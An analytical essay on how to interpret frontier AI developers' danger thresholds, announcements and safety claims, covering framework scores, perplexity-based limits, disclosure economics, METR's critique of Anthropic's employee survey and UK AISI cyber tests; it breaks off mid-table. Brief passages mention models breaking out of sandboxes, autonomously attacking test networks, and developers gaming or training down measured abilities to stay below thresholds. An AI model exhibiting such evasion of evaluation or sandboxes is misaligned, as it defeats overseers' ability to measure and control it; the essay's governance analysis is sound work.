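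The companies' safeguards are more alike than their labels. Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic offers one underlying model with tighter and looser restrictions, but it gives the two versions different names. Fable 5.2 hands some requests to an older model, while Mythos 5.2 has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. A security team deciding how much to worry about each model would learn more from knowing who can use the less restricted version than from the tier.

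### A score for every framework

The most systematic comparison of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores is a percentage, accompanied by the passages it is based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

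Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: the safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
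| Analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

The ceiling is the most useful of these numbers because it shows that better frameworks are already possible. Companies could triple the median score by copying one another. The ceiling is lowest for analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes thresholds, so even the industry's best practice is poor there.

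Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept, which makes their tiers hard to compare. A company could state, for example, that it accepts "no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people". Most frameworks instead use words such as "severe" and "acceptable". If each company tied its tiers to a probability and a size of harm, a reader could translate High into ASL-3, at least roughly. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance would make later weakening visible. They found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and say that outsiders need change logs with reasons to tell unjustified weakening from sensible revision.

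The low absolute scores deserve less weight than the comparisons. The researchers used a risk-management scheme that SaferAI itself had proposed earlier the same year, and it holds a young industry to practices that nuclear operators took decades to develop. They scored whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment. The ranking is also out of date. Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 34% about two months after the study came out, and Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, so a reader should not quote these scores for the current texts.

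### Cut-offs published in advance

The simplest remedy is for a developer to publish its tests, and the result that would put a model in a higher tier, before it trains the model. Stelling and colleagues recommend paired thresholds, one a measurable sign of danger and the other a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once the sign appears. If the developer can't meet the standard, it pauses.

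Before testing Astra, OpenAI could have defined "many hardened real-world critical systems" by announcing that it would try ten current products, with a fixed time limit and no human hints, and that success against four would count as "many". Readers in September would then have known how many systems OpenAI tried and whether the result passed.

There are good objections to fixed cut-offs. Tests can become too easy, and a cut-off on ExploitBench would be useless now that leading models score near the maximum. A company that knows the cut-off can release a version that falls just below it. A fixed cut-off can also understate a model's risk. Claude Opus 4 stayed within the acceptable range in its planning trial, and Anthropic was right not to rely on that result.

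A one-way rule would answer the last objection. The company would have to designate any model that crossed the line, but could also designate one that scored below it. It could replace a worn-out test if it published the new one before seeing any results. Outsiders still couldn't tell from a published score whether the company had tuned its models to stay under the line.

Someone also has to enforce the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This kind of law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay of November 30 calls for public authorities to have the power to block training or deployment when a model reaches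 a given level of ability and doesn't meet the safety standard for that level.

Legislators would then have to define the levels, which is the part the companies have found hardest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticizes an earlier legislative proposal from OpenAI for leaving the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessing bodies mostly to government, though the proposal explained in detail how federal law should override state law.

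### Perplexity as a common measure

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't depend on any company's list of dangerous abilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

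log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, the usual choice in the field, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

OpenAI published its scores from GPT-3.5 onward, which companies normally keep secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that models started to solve long-open mathematical problems consistently at around 0.76. At these scores, the typical probability a model gives to the correct token is 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they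 reach a concrete milestone in monitoring what their models do.

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, as part of their call for common standards. A News reports that they want the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Neither proposal is a finished rule. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, noted that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

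The easiest objection to fix concerns how models split text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 80 for each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 130 scores 0.62 and appears to be past the limit. Dividing the total by the passage's size in bytes would give both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested this when Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its own base model, MAI-2. Microsoft could compare its score directly with OpenAI's only because it uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data, a snapshot of OpenAI's own code.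 Other developers would need a shared test set that nobody had trained on.

A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The company's models improved enormously in that time, mainly through later training and step-by-step reasoning, and a perplexity limit would have captured very little of that improvement. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki concedes this. He also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small improvements near the bottom may hide large gains in ability.

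Developers could also manipulate the measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks the measure is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily game it by sabotaging the model's score on a known dataset.

Perplexity has supporters outside OpenAI. Cotra, of METR, called it a natural measure to track and to set limits around. A colleague of hers, writing in a personal capacity, thought it better than limits on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A company can reword its definition of a tier such as Critical, but its perplexity scores on a fixed dataset remain comparable from year to year. This makes perplexity more promising as an early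 warning that a developer's next model is a large step than as a line between safe and dangerous models.

Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on the models themselves, because a company that stops short of the line can keep improving its methods. It may then advance very quickly when the limit lifts, or lose the methods to a thief who ignores the limit. He would rather cap computing power or, as a second choice, delay the use of new models. Amodei wants the law to require such a delay. According to Mynavi News, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. With a waiting period, nobody has to agree on which score is dangerous, but someone still has to decide which models are "much more capable". As long as developers decide this with their own tests, they could disagree about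 it as they now disagree about Critical.

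## Developers' reasons to announce, delay or stay silent

A developer that writes its own definitions and runs its own tests can also choose, within limits, when to announce a crossing and how to describe it. Its interests can affect that choice without anyone lying. When test results are mixed, as they were for Claude Opus 4, honest staff could reach either conclusion, and they will usually know which one suits the company.

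### What a developer gains and what it pays

An announcement is good advertising, because a company that says its model may be able to break into well-defended systems is also saying that it has one of the strongest models in the world, and newspapers repeat this for free. The label can also help sell a product. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, organizations must pass a verification program to get the less restricted Mythos, but enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity program can still use it through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning service. Anthropic charges the same standard price for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so if the restriction earns Anthropic money, it does so by attracting customers.

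A developer that has warned of a danger also has a stronger claim to help write the rules on it, and some protection if things go wrong. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, a statement the company could point to after an attack.

Developers also have reasons not to announce. An announcement can lead to delayed releases, scrutiny from governments and critics, and filters that use computing power and block legitimate customers. In June 2026, Hindustan Times reports, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks while it reworked their safeguards. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, drawing on Politico, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its public positions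 on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, investors can also punish it for caution. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts could consider Anthropic slow and too safe, even if Anthropic had made the right call.

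A developer can reduce these costs by waiting to announce the danger until its safeguards are ready, as OpenAI did when it confirmed Astra's tier. The public then hears about the problem and the solution on the same day. A developer can also limit the model's abilities. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.2's gains in some skills that speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models, and kept it roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas. This partly supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that Anthropic held down the model's research abilities. It may also be a real safety measure, because customers can't use skills the model lacks. Either way, training down an ability before measuring it makes it easier for a developer to report that a released model is below the threshold.

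### When a costly act is evidence

The usual defense of these announcements is that they cost money, and economists have worked out when cost makes a claim believable. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and unproductive workers are worth 1. An amount y of education costs an unproductive worker y and a productive worker y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

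The education raises either worker's wage by 1, but it costs an unproductive worker y* and a productive worker only y*/2. For any requirement y* between 1 and 2, the education is worthwhile only for productive workers, so it separates the two groups even if it teaches nothing.

An expensive act meets Spence's condition for credibility only if it is a worse bargain for someone who is faking. Filters on biology questions turn away the same honest biologists whether or not the model could help build a weapon, so their cost alone can't separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. But a developer with a dangerous model also benefits from the expense, because the filters may prevent a disaster that it would partly pay for.

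Let F be the cost of needless safeguards, as before, B the gain from the publicity and influence that an announcement brings, and A the loss the developer itself avoids by guarding a model that really is dangerous. A developer with a harmless model gains from announcing when B > F. One with a dangerous model gains when B + A > F. The announcement tells the two apart only if

B < F < B + A

Suppose a developer that announces a crossing loses F, gains B whether or not its model is dangerous, and gains a further A if it is. If F is 1, B is 0.4 and A is 2, a developer with a harmless model would lose 0.6 by announcing, and one with a dangerous model would gain 1.4. If B rises to 1.5, both gain, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the model is dangerous. People who call danger claims marketing in effect believe that B is larger than F, and people who reply that designations are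 expensive believe the opposite.

A developer's sacrifice can also be evidence of its leaders' values rather than of its model's danger. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build its models, to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people were about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but a much larger share of those who can train a leading model. A company that cared only about speed would be more reluctant to move them than one that also cared about safety. The transfers are therefore decent evidence of what Anthropic's leaders value, but weak evidence of what its models can do.

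### Statements that cost nothing

A developer that writes "we cannot rule out a crossing" and adds no safeguards gives up nothing by saying so. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed statements of this kind in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows a fact, such as how dangerous an AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and sends a message that nobody can check. A receiver then decides how worried to be. The receiver wants the worry to equal the danger, but the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b. The receiver can't believe exact numbers, because a sender who expected to be believed would add b to each one. The receiver can sometimes still believe a message that only places the danger in a rough category.

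If every level of danger is equally likely and b is 0.1, the sender can credibly send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The receiver's worry is then the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose model's danger is exactly 0.3 wants the worry to be 0.4, which is equally far from both of these levels. Senders on either side of 0.3 therefore prefer the true message. Once b reaches 0.25, messages that have no direct consequences for the sender convey nothing.

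The upper category in this example is more than twice as wide as the lower one. A developer that wants outsiders to worry more can therefore give fairly precise reassurance, but its warnings are vague. The reverse is true for a developer that wants outsiders to worry less, so its reassurance is the vague part. In August, Anthropic described its speedup as "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97. This fits the second case but doesn't prove a motive, because a company might also choose vague wording to protect commercial information.

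Before discounting a statement, a reader has to decide which way the company would want to shade it, which depends on the audience. Investors may welcome news that AI has doubled the pace of research, but it may alarm legislators. Crawford and Sobel's model also assumes a single message that nobody checks. Developers make many statements, and outsiders eventually check some of them. A company that expects these checks has more reason to be accurate than the sender in the model.

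### How to read silence

Silence can be informative if the developer has evidence it could publish. Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) considered sellers who can stay silent about their products but can't lie about them. For example, ten developers might each have a test result for the safety of their model, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

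Suppose ten developers have different results, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). If outsiders assume that a silent developer has an average result, 5.5, those with 6 or more will publish. The silent ones now average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, followed by the one with 2. Only the developer with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing, so outsiders can safely assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

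This reasoning requires outsiders to know that the developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that it fails when they don't. Suppose outsiders think there is a probability q that a developer has finished its tests, and results are spread evenly from 0, the worst, to 1. Developers with poor results can now hide among those that have no results at all. A developer stays silent if its result is below

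t = s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − q)

If 75% of developers have test results, a third of those developers hide bad ones. A quarter of all developers are then silent because they have no results, and another quarter because their results are bad, so a silent developer is equally likely to be either kind. If 96% have results, only a sixth of those developers hide them, but four out of five silent developers are hiding something. Silence therefore becomes more informative as outsiders learn more about which tests a developer runs and when, even if they never see the results.

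With AI developers, q is often low. Before METR's November report, outsiders had little way of knowing that Anthropic's Model 4 existed, so they couldn't read anything into the company's silence about it. Anthropic's regular risk reports help because readers know the company has made an assessment, but the company can still leave things out. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

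Silence about a threshold can also be read in two ways, even when outsiders know that the developer has results. A legislator who thinks the company would hide a danger should read silence as a sign that the model crossed the threshold, while an investor who thinks it would boast of a breakthrough should read it as a sign that the model did not. Each is guessing which audience the company cares about more.

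### The charge that danger claims are marketing

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would damage smaller companies. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about Clark's fears of AI. The same accusation was made again in April 2026, when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a set of partners. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, traces the pattern back to 2019, when OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full and Amodei led the research team that built it. The post also notes that an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

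The charge concerns both sales and regulation. On sales, Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win large business customers, because the work that made its models safer also made them more reliable and easier to control. The magazine called Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI as much a long marketing message as a prophecy and call to action, but added that this did not make him insincere. Quartz also read the essay as a positioning statement, though a warning that helps a company's business can still be true.

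Tech Trenches' main evidence is that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, and its author admits that he can't prove anyone planned the timing. But Anthropic has had so many launches and financing events that this would often happen by chance. From June to November 2026 there were at least eight, including the confidential draft of its share-sale filing, which Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, and the listing on November 19. If eight events fall at random over six months, a random date has about a 60% chance of being within ten days of one, so the timing is weak evidence of planning.

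Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just sold $81 billion in shares can afford the overhead of government tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while a laboratory trying to catch up would pay the same with a fraction of the money. Hindustan Times mentions a related suspicion that calls for strict rules are meant to hold back open-weight models, which anyone can download, in favor of the closed models these companies sell. Rules that cost every developer the same do favor richer ones. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would burden Anthropic from the first day and smaller companies only if they got close to it.

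A bill that Anthropic drafted privately also fits badly with the accusation that it wants heavy regulation to crush its rivals. As Tech Trenches describes the leaked text, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That is a high bar, and the bill would also have replaced some state rules. The draft better supports the criticism that Anthropic asks for strong rules in public and weaker ones in private.

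### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published a list of things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its warnings. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that he said had cost the company money and improved safety. Mowshowitz reproduces much of the exchange. The table shows five of the decisions Amodei listed and what each is evidence of.

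| Decision | Cost, by Amodei's account | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Strict biology filters | Blocks honest researchers; rivals advertise looser models | Anthropic thinks its models could help make weapons |
| Keeping Mythos-class models from general release, February to June 2026 | Much of a lead of several months | Anthropic thought they could help attackers |
| Supporting California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Political risk | Anthropic wants some regulation |
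| Public clash with the Defense Department, February 2026 | Could have seriously damaged the company's future | Anthropic limits how governments use its models |
| Refusing companies under Chinese control | Short-term revenue | Anthropic's views on national security |

Only the decisions on biology filters and Mythos involved sacrifices that came from declaring a model dangerous. The others may well be evidence of the company's good character, but they would have required the same sacrifices if its models had been harmless.

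The Mythos decision is the strongest item on the list. A developer that wanted only publicity could have announced the danger and released the model a week later. But Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it gave up, so outsiders can't compare that loss with the value of four months of publicity. The company could afford it, as its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), although Mythos-class models became generally available only in the last month of that period.

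Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security. If those two fields account for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. This fits the idea that needless safeguards do more harm there than in biology, though Fable may get many more cybersecurity questions than biology questions.

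Anthropic also claims that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks had added nothing to safety, and the needless cost F was real. But the figures are relative, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5.1 blocked one request in a hundred or one in ten thousand, or how large F was. Fable's fallback to an older model also reduces the cost, because a customer who gets a weaker answer is less likely to leave than one who gets none.

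Some of the nine items on Calvin's list concern speed, including Anthropic's chip-design team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, and its heavy spending on using AI to accelerate its research. Others concern commitments, including the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy and a second framework that, in Calvin's view, has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed its models' break-ins mostly on a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back.

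Amodei described the speed items as ordinary business that predated his September call for a slower pace. He defended the framework changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, the draft bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's decisions had hurt the company substantially, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced it to act as it did.

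Neither list settles whether the danger claims are marketing. Calvin's items suggest that Anthropic pursues speed harder than its warnings would lead people to expect. They don't suggest its models are harmless, and a company spending this much to build stronger models is more likely to have dangerous ones. Someone could reasonably believe Anthropic's claims about capability and still distrust its promises of restraint.

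### What the share sale changed

Companies that must warn investors about risks have reason to list many of them, because investors can sue over an important omission and an unnecessary warning costs the company very little. As with precautionary designations, if an extra warning costs a thousandth as much as a missing one, the company should include any risk with a probability above about 0.1%.

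Anthropic's IPO filing of October 26, 2026 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The article also cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share sales, as saying that sprawling lists of risks are common. Even so, Anthropic's list was unusually long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares the list with SpaceX's, which took up 38 of more than 250 pages.

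The filing's length is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic believes its models are, and two critics thought the filing played down the dangers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it has little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk, and thinks Anthropic understated how much it would pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. These complaints are compatible with over-disclosure, because a company that wants both to avoid lawsuits and to sell shares will mention every danger but describe the worst ones calmly.

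A company that tells investors something has happened can face legal claims if it hasn't, whereas a warning that something "could" happen is almost impossible to prove false. This discourages companies from exaggerating what has happened. American courts have also treated it as misleading to present a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialized, which may help explain why Anthropic's wording on research acceleration moved from a possibility to a past event and then to a threshold met. Readers should give more weight to a developer's change from "could" to "has" than to warnings of any length.

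Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that it had postponed pre-training its next model by more than a month to protect its model weights, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as a proactive decision to hold the company to a higher standard of safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic described the same delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the earlier one makes the later one more credible, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in a document where false statements carry legal risk.

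On November 30, the day of Amodei's announcement, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't show that investors rewarded the delay, or even that the delay didn't hurt the share price, because several other things happened that day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists reports of an upcoming Anthropic announcement on encryption, speculation about strong November revenue, and the stock's addition to MSCI's global indexes at the close, which forces funds that track them to buy. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, adds that the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, Alphabet rose 7.4%, and bargain hunters were probably buying after Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offer price the week before.

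*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) rightly concludes that outsiders can't tell which of these mattered. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't separate the causes either, but still infers that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. That inference is too strong, because a larger gain from everything else could hide a loss of a few percent from the delay. Investors had also known about a delay since October, so the share price may already have reflected it.

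### What would it have cost if it were false?

The most useful question about any of these statements is what the developer would have lost if it were false. The table applies this question to five of them.

| Statement | Cost to the developer if false |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 7: cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Stopped work and extra monitoring for a model that didn't need them |
| OpenAI, September 1: Astra is Critical | Its strongest functions withheld from most customers for no reason |
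| Anthropic, August 14: AI speeds up progress "by less than a factor of 2" | Nothing, unless someone with the private figures objected |
| Anthropic, November 10: the automated-research threshold is met | Possible lawsuits, though a claim based on expectations is hard to disprove |
| Anthropic, November 30: pre-training delayed by at least six weeks | Little, unless an employee or a later document exposed it |

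To apply the test, a reader should count only the losses the developer would bear, subtract what it would gain from people believing the false statement, and ask who could discover the truth and how soon. The delay shows why discovery matters. In the comments on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone inside would probably blow the whistle. If that is right, a false announcement would have been risky for the company, but outsiders cannot precisely estimate the chance of a whistleblower.

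People ask what a developer would gain from a false warning more often than they ask what it would gain from a false reassurance. A developer that wrongly reports that a model is below a threshold keeps its customers, its release date and its ordinary safeguards, and faces consequences only if someone finds out. A reassurance that nobody outside the company can check therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as a warning.

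## Outside checks on what developers say

Whether outsiders can catch a false reassurance depends mostly on what the developer lets them see. Most readers have only the published documents. Some organizations can test the model, and a very few have seen a company's internal records and talked to its staff.

### What each kind of access can establish

A reader with only public documents can check whether a developer's statement fits its own definitions, its earlier statements and the results it chose to publish. Ho and Berg found the odd cut-off in Anthropic's planning trial this way. But that reader can't find facts the company left out, such as the 1.97 figure behind Anthropic's August statement.

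Testing the model produces new evidence, but success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a test network can do so at least under those conditions, while one that fails may have had too little time or poor tools. Testers also need a version without refusals and filters, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. The results apply only to the model tested. Tests of Anthropic's public models in October 2026 could not have revealed how good its unreleased Model 4 was, or how fast the company's research was moving.

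Evaluators with internal access can find out what the company knew and whether its public summary was fair, but they depend on what the company chooses to show them and usually can't publish it.

### METR's review of the February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but judged that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it.

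Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, the results would have looked like unanimous agreement that the model was unlikely to qualify. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

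Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only on the worrying answers can only make the result less worrying. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one without a clear answer.

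Employees could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule ASL-4 in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this might have lowered their answers. It also doubted that people can judge such things well. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

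METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had ruled out full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. This turned out to be the more important objection, because when Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met in November, it relied on faster progress and did not claim that its models could replace its researchers.

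METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the risk report. By May the public had used Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR's own tests also supported the conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the risk report if it had no other evidence. A skeptical reader in February was therefore right to be unconvinced, even though the claim was probably true.

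METR published a second version of the review that took into account two corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one respondent had never directly answered, and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections make the summary more accurate but leave the survey as weak as before. METR's more useful recommendation was for Anthropic to report measures that change earlier, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research. By the autumn Anthropic was showing METR figures for both, though METR's review may not have been the reason.

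### The verdict without the evidence

METR did the May review under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic read the text before publication and could remove sensitive information, and METR could state whether anything had been removed. Anthropic removed nothing. But it also had a general right to veto publication, which METR attributes to the process still being a pilot. METR hopes to end that right. Readers were protected because METR could say publicly, throughout, that it was doing the review, so if Anthropic had used its veto, people would have known that a review had gone unpublished.

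METR had different terms for its pilot assessment of four companies, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could redact information but couldn't block publication. However, a company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, so one that disliked the findings could drop out of the report without readers knowing it had taken part.

The pilot report states that, except where METR notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This lets readers treat the published reasoning as roughly the whole case, without having to wonder whether a decisive fact was redacted. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on sabotage by Anthropic's models, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

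Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report left readers with the conclusion but not the evidence for it. Readers can know that qualified people with unusual access reached that conclusion, how confident those people were, and whether the hidden material mattered to it. But they can't check the reasoning or revise the conclusion when a new fact comes out, because they don't know what supported it.

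The evaluator's chance of error also limits how sure a reader can become. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a claim and thinks the evaluator has a one in ten chance of getting such a question wrong. If the evaluator endorses the claim, the reader should be about 90% confident. The evidence inside the company may be overwhelming, but it can't make the reader more confident if they can't see it.

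### What the British government's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, runs its own tests of leading models' cyber abilities. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on standalone hacking puzzles and on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking this network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first model to take over the whole test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

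The results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real step up and could help attackers. They don't show that it could break into a well-defended company, because the network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

The tests also showed that Anthropic's model was not unusual for long, as AISI soon tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and it became the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in April. Its score presumably changed because AISI used different tasks or made new attempts, so the three-point gap between the two models means little. An outsider who read Anthropic's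 announcement as news about Anthropic alone would have missed the more useful finding, that another developer's model soon had similar abilities.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer version of the model that OpenAI placed in its Critical tier in September.

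| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
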